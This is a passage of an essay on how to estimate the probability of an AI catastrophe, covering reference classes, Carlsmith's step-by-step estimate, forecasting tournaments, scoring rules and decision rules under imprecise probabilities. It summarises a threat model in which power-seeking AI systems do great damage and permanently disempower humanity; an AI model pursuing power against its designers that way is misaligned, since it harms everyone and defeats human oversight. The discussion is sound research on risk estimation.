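A skeptic can defend such a view with a reference class of arguments instead of events. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes people who find no specific flaw in the case for AI risk but object that it is abstract and that "arguments in that class are fairly often wrong in unexpected ways". This is a reasonable objection, but it requires deciding which past arguments belong in the class. The class could include the 1970s predictions of mass famine, which failed, or the physicists' argument in the 1930s that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, which was correct. Someone who is already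 skeptical will find the first comparison more natural.

### Breaking the catastrophe into steps

The main alternative to finding a reference class for the whole catastrophe is to divide it into steps. If it requires steps A, B and C, its probability is

P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

The best-known example comes from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith on AI systems that seek power against their designers' intentions. It concerns systems that can make plans, understand their strategic situation and match people at important tasks. Carlsmith estimated the probability of an *existential catastrophe* by 2070, meaning one that destroys humanity or most of its potential:

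| Step, given the earlier ones | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
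| That amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Splitting the estimate into steps makes it easier to see where two people disagree, because someone who thinks 5% is far too high has to say which step is less likely than Carlsmith supposed. But small changes to several steps compound. Raising the first five probabilities to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, an increase of at most twelve percentage points each, doubles the result to 10%. Carlsmith later raised his own estimate to about 10%.

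Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one is estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened, and people find this difficult. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal gives the example of Nate Silver, who in 2015 estimated Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver imagined six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, or about 2% overall. But a candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the fifth should be higher. The same may be true of AI. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars' worth of damage despite everyone's precautions, our defenses are probably worse than we thought.

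A list of steps can also make the final probability too low by leaving out other routes to the same outcome. For example, Carlsmith's steps don't cover people who deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe.

### From single values to distributions

Carlsmith gives each step a single probability, but people disagree widely about those numbers. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, asked researchers to review his report, and their median estimate of the overall risk was 9.15%. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* fits a distribution to the reviewers' answers. Under that distribution, about 10% of experts would put the risk above 17%, and about 5% above 27%.

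In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates, whose background is in health economics, used the spread in people's estimates to argue that the risk is lower than people think. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk how likely each of six steps toward catastrophe would be if someone builds AGI. Their average answers multiply to 18.7%. Bates then treated the answers to each step as a range of possible values, and repeatedly picked one value from each range and multiplied them together. This lowered the headline estimate to 1.6%, and more than half of the results were below 3%.

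An example with three steps shows how this can happen. Suppose that each step has a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1, and we think both values equally likely. The average for each step is 0.5, and 0.5³ is 12.5%. But if we pick the values separately for each step, we get:

| Steps with the high value | How often | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 72.9% |
| 2 | 3 in 8 | 8.1% |
| 1 | 3 in 8 | 0.9% |
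| 0 | 1 in 8 | 0.1% |

The product is 8.1% or less seven times out of eight, because one low value is enough to make it small. In this sense, we probably live in a low-risk world.

However, the average of the four products, weighted by how often they occur, is still 12.5%, because the average product of independently drawn values always equals the product of their averages. So Bates's 1.6% describes a typical result, while the average would stay near 18.7%. Our credence in a catastrophe should be the average. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 40% or zero should have a credence of 20%, even though the risk is 20% in neither case.

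The spread is still useful for deciding what to investigate. Bates recommends spending much more on finding out whether we are in a high-risk or low-risk world, and suggests starting with whether it will be easy to make AI systems do what we want.

The calculation also depends on drawing each step's probability separately, which raises Silver's problem again. If the same unknown fact made all three probabilities in our example high or all three low, the product would be 72.9% half the time and 0.1% the other half, averaging 36.5%.

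### Does each step need a reference class?

After dividing the catastrophe into steps, we still have to justify the probability of each one. For the first of Carlsmith's steps, we could use the record of ambitious technologies, as Davidson did for AGI, though current AI systems are better evidence by now. For the fourth, we could look at how often companies release products with serious defects. These reference classes raise the usual difficulties, but they are closer to the question than mammoths are to AI catastrophe as a whole.

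There is no comparable record for the fifth step, in which AI systems permanently disempower humanity. Self-described experts in Bates's survey also differed most from the full group on this step. They averaged 75.9%, compared with 57.0% for the full group, while the gap on the other steps was at most seven points. The sixth step depends partly on what we value, so no frequency could settle it.

One unsupported step is enough to make the whole product uncertain. If Carlsmith's fifth value could be anywhere from 4% to 80% and his other five were exactly right, the total would lie between 0.5% and 10%. Even estimates of asteroid risk have this problem, as titotal points out. We know roughly how often large asteroids strike the Earth, but we have no data on how often humanity would deflect one.

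A long record of smaller events does not always help either. Researchers have compiled over 13,000 terrorist attacks, and the numbers of deaths follow a regular curve. When titotal extended that curve to the death of all humanity, it gave a 3 in a billion chance of extinction over fifty years. But the recorded death tolls span about three powers of ten and the extension covers another seven, so a slight downward bend in the curve would make the result at least a thousand times smaller.

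The Analytica model lets users who doubt the steps combine them with comparisons, such as the one between humans and a more capable species. Users can give the steps three times as much weight as the comparisons, or the reverse. But they have to choose those weights, just as Freitas-Groff had to choose weights for his reference classes.

### How the question changes the answer

In one survey that titotal describes, AI experts estimated the chance of human extinction within five years. Their answers ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean of these two extremes is about 5%, and the geometric mean is 1 in a million.

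One of titotal's explanations is that probabilities have no natural lower limit. A guess at Tanzania's population can only be wrong by a limited factor, because we know the population is between 10,000 and 20 billion, but a tiny probability can always be a thousand times smaller. Another explanation is misplaced modesty. Someone who knows nothing about volcanoes may say that there is a 5% chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next fifty years, because 1% would sound overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which is 700 times lower than 5%.

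Wording also affects answers to less extreme questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers' median date for advanced AI differed by more than 69 years depending on whether the question was about automating labor or about machines that can do most jobs as well as people. The Forecasting Research Institute also had to correct its report on the panel's early surveys because of an error involving a question that asked people to predict other people's judgements, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

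It is often hard to separate the effect of a question's wording from the effect of who answers it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard answered nearly the same question as AI researchers had in 2023. The audience's median answer was between 40% and 60%, while the researchers' was 5%. But the audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, their question added the word "unimpeded", they picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and AI had advanced for two years.

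The researchers had also selected themselves. Of about 20,000 invited, 2,778 took part. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich read the questions and declined because he thought many of them presupposed the idea of an existential threat.

In an experiment that titotal quotes, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, it first gave people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them to fill in the X in a "1 in X" chance of extinction.

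| Median answer | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after examples |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000. The institute changed both the format and the examples, so we don't know which mattered more. Commenters on the tournament's announcement suggested testing the two separately by giving unlikely examples as percentages and common ones, such as the chance of rolling a five, as odds.

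We also don't know how experts would respond. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected the effect to be smaller for experts, because most had already thought about the subject, and for superforecasters, because they are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but a much smaller effect could still matter a lot. If the format lowered the AI experts' answers by a factor of only a thousand, their 3% would become 0.003%.

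However, the public attributed a similar share of the total risk to AI in both formats, two fifths in the first and half in the second. People seem to have had a fairly stable opinion about how dangerous AI is compared with other threats, but almost no opinion about how large the AI risk or the total risk is.

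## Can a track record show whose estimate to trust?

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and AI experts put it at 3%. Nobody can score either number yet, but we can score other forecasts by the same people. If one group has usually been closer to the truth on those, that could be a reason to trust its extinction estimate more, though its accuracy may not carry over.

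This is another statistical syllogism:

- Most of this forecaster's past forecasts were good.
- This is one of her forecasts.
- So it is probably good.

A forecaster's past questions are the reference class, and we can divide them as we divided the spectators at the rodeo. She may be excellent on elections, mediocre on technology and untested on anything more than five years away. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with a superb record on elections who announces, without giving evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Her record shouldn't make us expect aliens, because we have no reason to think that skill at forecasting elections extends to forecasting alien landings. Narayanan and Kapoor think the same is true of AI catastrophe.

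The opposing view is that good forecasters have a general skill. Most superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% of a geopolitical tournament, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* cites research that found their performance persisted for several years. If they succeed because they gather varied information and guard against common biases, these habits should help with other subjects. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the habits work in geopolitics, but reply that no training produces good forecasts where there is little evidence. The tournament partly tests how far the skill carries over.

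### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. They concerned AI, biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how much probability each group had given to what actually happened on four AI benchmarks:

| Benchmark result | Superforecasters | Experts |
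|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A low percentage here isn't necessarily a mistake, since someone who thinks a score is equally likely to fall in any of ten ranges will give 10% to whichever range turns out to be right. But both groups underestimated the pace of progress, and the experts were closer every time.

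The four results are far from independent, because much of each is explained by language models improving faster than most people expected. If we count them as a single surprise, they favor the experts by a factor of between two and four. If they were independent, we could multiply the ratios of the two columns, and the results would be about 65 times as probable on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters'.

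The superforecasters were closer on green technology. Their median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 per kilogram, the experts' was $3.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tons that year, while superforecasters had forecast 320,000 tons and experts 600,000.

So the experts expected more technological change in both fields, which helped them on AI and hurt them on energy. They have the better record if we treat a forecast of AI catastrophe as a forecast about AI. If we treat it as a forecast that a new technology will have dramatic effects, their worse record on these two energy technologies also counts.

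The groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most accurate group scored only 0.18 standard deviations better than the least accurate, a difference that could easily be chance. Both did much better than a sample of the educated public, which scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

However, individual forecasters did not beat two very simple algorithms, one that always predicted no change and another that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. (The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change algorithm, but none that it beat the trend.)

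The success of the no-change algorithm is a good reason to be careful with track records. Applied to human extinction, the algorithm would predict every year that humanity survives, and it would be right until the year extinction happened. Nobody would conclude from its accuracy on energy prices that extinction is impossible. But we make the same kind of inference if we trust a superforecaster's 0.38% estimate only because of her score on the 38 questions.

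### Do accurate forecasters worry less?

The institute also compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-range risks. The correlations were close to zero for every risk it examined, and none was statistically significant. If the most accurate participants had all given low estimates, or all high ones, we might have trusted their estimates over the others'.

Skill and risk estimates could still be related, because 38 questions measure skill poorly. If luck accounts for three quarters of the variation in participants' scores, a true correlation of 0.2 between skill and risk estimates would show up as about 0.1, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 169 people.

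Forecasting records are often too noisy to show which forecaster is better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs. The professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question, but if the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

### The Millennium Prize forecast

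In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040.

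Panelists with low forecasts often mentioned a base rate, which was that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. We can see what this record implies by treating it as a 4% chance per year. Starting from the middle of 2025, the chance of at least one more solution would be

1 − 0.96^2.5 ≈ 10% by the end of 2027,

about 20% by the end of 2030, and about 47% by the end of 2040. The first two figures match the panel's medians. This may be a coincidence, since the base rate covers solutions by anyone and the panel's question required substantial help from AI. Panelists with high forecasts mostly ignored the record or argued that AI had made it irrelevant.

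They were right. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI used an internal AI system to solve the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on it and announced the next day that the steps were valid. So an event that the median expert gave a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2027 had happened twice by November 2026.

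The official result may take longer. The panel's question depends on credible reports from the Clay Institute that a solution exists, and on a majority of five specialists agreeing that the AI's part was original, important and probably impossible without AI. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that a computer check is not enough under the prize rules, and that mathematicians must also understand the proof and it must gain broad acceptance. The forecasting question doesn't require the institute to award the prize, so it may still resolve as "yes" in time. If it doesn't, a panelist who gave 3% will get an excellent score for 2027.

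The prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, and many panelists with low forecasts argued that this made the earlier dates almost impossible to meet, whatever AI could do. Their forecasts were partly about the Clay Institute's procedures, so the two proofs are weaker evidence that these panelists misjudged AI.

We also can't use the result to decide which group to trust, because experts, superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. It does favor some individuals over others. A tenth of the experts gave at least 44.5% for 2027, and a quarter gave 3% or less. An expert who said 44.5% gave the event about 15 times the probability that an expert who said 3% did.

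Other AI forecasts from the period were also too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored his own forecasts and those of various groups. He sits on the panel and had given the Millennium question 7% for 2027. The panel's median forecast was that AI would score 75% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by 2030, but AI systems reached 94% by September 2026. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic.

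Todd's evidence suggests that we should listen to the heads of AI companies about how fast AI will improve. Speed matters for the risk, because the 2026 panel's median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. A good record of predicting speed can help us choose between these scenarios, but it doesn't show whether 10% is right for the rapid one, because that depends on how dangerous such systems would be and how well people would respond.

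### Can we detect exaggerated small risks?

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a better track record would not show whose estimate to trust, even if AI catastrophe belonged to the same class as ordinary questions. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk at 1% and another puts it at one in a million. The first could have the better overall record and still exaggerate all small risks enormously, because this error hardly affects a forecaster's score.

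Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. The true probabilities in both sets are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor find that we would need about a trillion forecasts from each for a 95% chance that F gets the better Brier score. With the *logarithmic score*, we would need about a hundred million. That score penalizes a forecaster by −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability given to what actually happened. They conclude that such exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable".

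Their calculation is in a footnote, and we can redo it. Let ε be G's minimum of 0.01.

1. F and G use different rules only for events with a true probability *p* below ε, which make up a share ε of all events.
2. On such an event, F's expected Brier score is better by (ε − p)². The average of this for *p* between 0 and ε is ε²/3.
3. Over all events, F's expected advantage is therefore ε × ε²/3 = ε³/3, or about 0.0000003 per question.
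4. Luck makes the scores vary much more than this. Even F's Brier score has a variance V of about 0.04 from one question to the next, because likely events sometimes don't happen.
5. With N questions each, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of √(2V/N). For a 95% chance that F comes out ahead, F's expected advantage must be about 1.645 times as large as this.

Solving for N gives

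N = 1.645² × 2V / (ε³/3)²,

which is about two trillion. For the logarithmic score, the expected advantage is ε²/4 and the variance is 0.25, so we would need about two billion questions. Narayanan and Kapoor use a variance of about 0.1 for both scores and leave out constant factors, which explains the differences. Their trillion is about right, and their hundred million is too low.

Nearly all of these questions are needed only because F and G answer different ones. If F happens to get more predictable questions than G, F will score better for that reason alone, and such differences average out only over an enormous number of questions.

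Suppose instead that they answer the *same* questions. Whenever the true probability is at least 1%, they give the same forecast and get the same score, so luck affects both equally. Only the other questions can separate them. On these, F gains a tiny amount, ε² − p², if the event doesn't happen. If it does happen, which has a probability of *p*, F loses about 2(ε − p). The variance of the difference is then roughly the average of 4p(ε − p)² over these questions, which is ε³/3, multiplied by their share ε. This makes ε⁴/3, and the number of questions falls to

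N = 1.645² × (ε⁴/3) / (ε³/3)² = 1.645² × 3/ε² ≈ 81,000.

This assumes that the total difference follows a bell curve, which is slightly optimistic when only a few rare events occur. Allowing for that brings the number to about 100,000. With the logarithmic score, the number is about 140,000.

Counting events makes it easier to see why. Among 100,000 questions, about 1,000 have a true probability below 1%. G gives each of them 1%, which implies that about ten of the events will happen, but on average only five do. F and G agree on the other 99,000 questions, so we can drop those. We don't need to know the true probabilities to do this, because we can see where the forecasts differ. Roth and colleagues' Reconcile algorithm starts the same way.

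Larger exaggerations are easier to catch. Suppose one forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events, another gives each one in a million, and none happens. If 1% were right, the chance of this would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. So a few hundred shared questions are enough to show that someone who gives 1% to every remote danger is exaggerating. Smaller probabilities remain hard to test, because ruling out one in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 events, none of which happened.

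Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore a reason not to compare the overall scores of people who answered different questions, but it doesn't show that exaggeration can't be detected. To look for exaggeration, the Forecasting Research Institute could give superforecasters and AI experts the same few hundred questions about unlikely events, such as a coup in a stable country or a large earthquake in a particular city. This seems worth doing, given how much the public's estimates of extinction changed with the answer format and the examples.

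The test would reveal a general habit of overestimating small risks, but it would not show that AI catastrophe is a small risk. An expert might pass it with accurate forecasts for coups and earthquakes and still give AI extinction 3% because of what she believes about AI. We would then have to decide whether her 3% belongs with her other forecasts of unlikely events, which is again a choice of reference class.

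### Does scoring push estimates up?

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the logarithmic score encourages high estimates. Someone who gives a probability of 0 to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so a forecaster who is unsure should choose the higher end of her range.

Suppose she can't decide between 1% and one in a million. If she reports 1% and the truth is one in a million, she loses about 0.01 on average compared with a correct forecast. If she makes the opposite mistake, she loses about 0.08. (The Brier score treats the two mistakes alike, and each costs about 0.0001.)

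But this doesn't make her exaggerate. If she considers the two values equally likely, her best report under either score is their average, about 0.5%, which is also her credence. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the median of her range might be closer to what we mean by her true belief. That may be so when she describes her opinion, but she should use the average when deciding how much to pay for protection.

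### Rewarding forecasters for predicting one another

The tournament rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts, which researchers call *reciprocal scoring*. If you know that other people are studying a question carefully but know nothing about their opinions, your best guess at their answer may be the one you would reach by studying it carefully yourself. This makes the method less circular than it sounds. In tests on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, reciprocal scoring produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring.

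The argument assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, and that they have no better way to predict each other's answers than by seeking the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the first assumption for AI catastrophe, because there is so little evidence to find. The second is also doubtful now that the institute has published the 2022 medians. A participant who believes the risk is 10% but expects the others to answer 0.4% will earn the most by answering 0.4%. If everyone expects 0.4%, everyone will answer 0.4% and be rewarded, and the same would be true of 0.01% or 20%.

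This objection mainly concerns later rounds of the tournament, because the 2022 participants had no earlier round to copy and their answers stayed far apart. But it also affects how we read the low median estimate of 0.24% for extinction from the five AI experts who best predicted other participants' forecasts. These experts evidently understood the other participants well, but we need both assumptions to conclude that they also understood AI better.

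Researchers can check reciprocal scoring against the truth only on questions whose answers they can find out, so its success with Covid-19 policies doesn't show that it works equally well on questions whose answers they can't find out. Concluding that it does would be another inference from a reference class.

### Why multicalibration can't settle it

We could apply multicalibration to forecasters. The classes might include questions about AI, questions about rare events and questions with distant deadlines, and we would correct the forecasts in any class where they were miscalibrated.

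A track record could show whose estimates to trust on AI milestones. The expert panel regularly answers new questions, many of which have deadlines in 2027 or 2030. Once enough outcomes are known, we could measure how far the panel's forecasts about mathematics tend to lag behind events and adjust its next ones. Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject forecasts of extinction as a basis for policy, accept that a good record of forecasting milestones is evidence of accuracy on future milestones.

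However, the method cannot test forecasts of AI catastrophe, because a class with no observed cases has no rate for a forecast to match. Estimates of 0.38%, 3% and 90% would all pass. Reconcile can detect that superforecasters and experts disagree about extinction, but it also needs outcomes to determine whose forecasts to correct.

We could add a broader class that does have outcomes, such as predictions that a new technology would kill a tenth of humanity within a given period. Suppose we found 50 whose deadlines had passed, all of them false. A correction would pull every forecast in the class toward zero. But even if the true rate were 3%, we would see no catastrophe in 50 cases about 22% of the time, so we could not use the record to choose between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%. We would need roughly 1,500 cases to estimate a rate of about 1% to within half a percentage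 point. Those cases would also have to resemble AI catastrophe closely enough for the guarantee to cover it, and people who disagree about AI also disagree about whether such cases do.

The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, the experts will have a better record on when AGI arrives, but still no record on whether it causes a catastrophe.

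## How should one decide when the number depends on the class?

Rival reference classes matter for a decision only if they lead to different choices, and often they don't.

Take the language model that says two countries signed a treaty in 1887. Suppose a publisher uses the model to fill in dates for a reference book. Having an editor look up a date costs $1, and a wrong date in print costs $4 to correct. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, printing it unchecked costs $4 × (1 − p) on average, which is less than $1 when *p* is above 0.75. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, proves the general rule. If the probabilities are calibrated, the cheapest policy is to rely on an answer when its probability is above

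1 − (cost of checking)/(cost of an error).

The model was right on 78% of benchmark answers with the same stated confidence, but on only 60% of questions about minor treaties. With a $1 check, the two classes give this advice:

| Cost of an error | Threshold | Benchmark class (0.78) | Minor treaties (0.60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 0.50 | Print | Print |
| $4 | 0.75 | Print | Check |
| $10 | 0.90 | Check | Check |

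The two reference classes lead to different decisions only if an error costs between 2.5 and about 4.5 times as much as a check. Outside that range, the publisher doesn't have to choose between them.

Sometimes nobody can check, and the alternative is to give no answer. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, count a right answer as a gain of 1, an error as a loss of L, and a refusal to answer an answerable question as a loss of C. The model should then answer when

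p ≥ (L − C)/(1 + L).

If a correct answer scores 1 and an error scores −10, the probability of being correct must exceed 0.91 to justify answering when refusing scores 0, but only 0.73 when refusing scores −2. So a probability of 0.78 can be high enough when the user has no other source of help.

Knowing more answers doesn't guarantee better decisions about when to give them. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75% of the answerable questions in Lei and colleagues' test, compared with 62% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. But Gemini scored higher on their measure of utility, 0.82 against 0.73, because it avoided more of the costly errors and more often declined questions that had no definite answer. (Language models also judged how costly each error would be, so the costs are themselves estimates.)

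Developers can build a threshold into training as well. Under the scoring rule in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a model with a threshold of 0.85 scores 0.15 for a right answer, loses 0.85 for a wrong one and gets nothing for "I don't know". Answering then scores better than abstaining, on average, only if the model is right more than 85% of the time. The rule encourages caution, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how often the model is right.

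### Many answers and one answer

If the publisher prints 1,000 treaty dates unchecked, it should expect about 220 errors costing $880 at the benchmark rate, or 400 errors costing $1,600 at the treaty rate. Checking all the dates would cost $1,000. If the errors are independent, chance will typically change either cost by only $50 or $60, so the total will show which class was the better guide. The publisher could find out more cheaply by checking a hundred dates first. A single date is weak evidence, since an error is only 1.8 times as probable under the treaty rate as under the benchmark rate.

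Even a policy needs a margin for error. Brom studied models that choose from a list of options, such as which department should handle a customer's message. Software can act on the confident choices and pass the rest to a person, and its operator may promise that, say, 95% of the automatic choices will be right. The obvious method is to use the lowest confidence threshold that meets this target in a sample. This method missed the target in 147 of 190 evaluations, because a threshold that only just meets the target in a sample will miss it on new data about half the time. A stricter method, which requires statistical evidence that the accuracy is high enough, met the target in all 190.

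That evidence requires a large enough sample. Under a similar rule, Brom calculates that a promise of 95% needs at least 58 accepted answers without an error, and a promise of 99% needs at least 298. The promise also covers only cases like those in the sample. When Brom set the threshold for one model in English, the 95% promise held in only 8 of 51 other locales.

Now suppose that a lawyer's case depends on the date of the treaty. If a check costs $100 and an error would cost $100,000, the threshold for skipping the check is a 0.999 probability that the answer is correct. The estimate is lower than that in every class, so she should look up the date. The high stakes make the decision easier because a check costs so little compared with an error.

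The hard case is a single high-stakes answer that nobody can check in time, such as advice on which of two treatments to choose. Like Jolie, the patient will see only one outcome, so she can't judge her choice by results across many cases of her own. She can still ask how the same rule has worked for other patients. A government deciding what to do about AI catastrophe can't do that, because there are no earlier cases.

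### Does a government have to justify the number?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a government should not use such estimates at all. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

- A government should limit people's freedom only for reasons it can justify to them.
- A forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic by pointing to similar cases, to a reliable theory, or to a record of accurate forecasts.
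- Estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI have none of these to support them.
- So a government should not use them to justify limiting people's freedom.

Their example is a ban on releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify. The ban would hurt the people and companies who benefit from open models, and a forecaster's hunch is a poor reason to give them for it.

On theory, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that some forecasters assume an AI system needs about as much computation as a human brain. This assumption is much less certain than the physics of asteroids, and even if it were true, it wouldn't tell us whether people would lose control of the system.

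Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to such forecasts as research or as a help to private decisions. They also largely agree with Scott Alexander that giving a unique event a probability is fine in principle.

One reader commented that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary, or that restrictions would probably make the risk worse, as their essay also claims. The reader accepted their advice to prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but asked whether we shouldn't also make sure that the policies help if the risk is high.

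Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable rule for coercion. But if the risk is real, a government that lets companies go ahead exposes people to a danger they never agreed to, and those people could ask for a justification too.

The best argument for stating a number anyway is practical. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 66 sources on dangers such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. Every source that discussed AI relied at least partly on opinion. Beard and colleagues still think we need numbers, because someone has to set priorities among the dangers, and reducing one can increase another. They add that anyone who gives a subjective probability has to give reasons for it, which lets others challenge or revise it.

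On this view, the number summarizes a justification but doesn't replace it. This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint, since they also want forecasters to explain their evidence. The complaint still applies to a survey that reports a median without reasons.

### A measure that costs $20 billion

Suppose a government is considering a safety measure that costs $20 billion and would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by a tenth, whatever that risk is. Count the catastrophe as a loss of $100 trillion. We can try four probabilities: the 0.01% and 1% that Narayanan and Kapoor contrast, the 3% that AI experts gave for extinction in the 2022 tournament, and the 10% that the 2026 panel gave for a catastrophe if progress is rapid. (These describe different events, but we can ignore that here.)

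| Probability of catastrophe | Expected loss avoided | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1 billion | −$19 billion |
| 1% | $100 billion | $80 billion |
| 3% | $300 billion | $280 billion |
| 10% | $1,000 billion | $980 billion |

The measure breaks even at a risk of 0.2%. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 10% should therefore both support it, while someone who puts it at 0.01% should oppose it.

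The table treats the reduction of a tenth as known, but that figure is as hard to justify as the probability. Another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that a policymaker needs to know what difference a measure would make. With AI, it is unclear what would happen without the measure, because companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. If the measure cut the risk by only a hundredth, it would break even at a probability of 2%, and the 1% row would also become negative.

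Suppose the government rejects the measure and declines to name any probability. We can still work out which beliefs would support that choice. If the only candidates are 0.01% and 1%, and the second has a weight of *w*, the average probability is above 0.2% whenever *w* is above about 0.19. So by ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, rejecting the measure makes sense only if the government thinks there is less than about a one in five chance that 1% is the right figure. The decision still depends on this weighting when officials refuse to state a number, but the weighting is harder to challenge because it is unstated.

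That reply is strong, but it assumes that a choice reveals a belief. The philosopher Mark Kaplan distinguishes being indifferent between two options from being undecided. A discount of one dollar would settle the matter for an indifferent government, but even a discount of a billion dollars might not settle it for an undecided one, because the measure would then break even at 0.19%, still between 0.01% and 1%. The government has to choose either way, but its choice may not reflect any weighting.

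### Using a set of probabilities

We can represent this kind of indecision with an *imprecise probability*, a range or set of probabilities for cases where the evidence doesn't support a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee in which each member has one precise opinion. For a coin that has been tossed many times and landed heads about half the time, every member says 0.5. For a coin that nobody has examined, the members' answers may range from 0 to 1. Assigning a single credence of 0.5 to both coins would hide this difference.

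In this picture, each rival reference class supplies one member of the committee. For AI catastrophe, the members' probabilities are 0.01%, 1%, 3% and 10%, and each is updated separately when new evidence comes in.

The committee then needs a decision rule. Under *maximality*, one option beats another only if it has the higher expected value according to every member. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) explains that this rule can't rank two options once one member's probability is below the break-even point and another's is above it. That is the case here, so the rule permits both buying the measure and rejecting it. If the member who says 0.01% left, the others would agree to buy it. A similar rule, *E-admissibility*, permits any option that is best according to at least one member, so it also permits both here.

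The worst-case rule, or *Γ-maximin*, picks the option whose lowest expected value across the members is highest. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) likens this to a game against nature, in which nature picks the probability that is worst for us. For both options, the lowest value comes from the member with the 10% estimate. Without the measure, the expected loss is $10 trillion. With it, the risk falls to 9%, and the expected loss plus the cost of the measure is $9.02 trillion, so under this rule the government should buy the measure.

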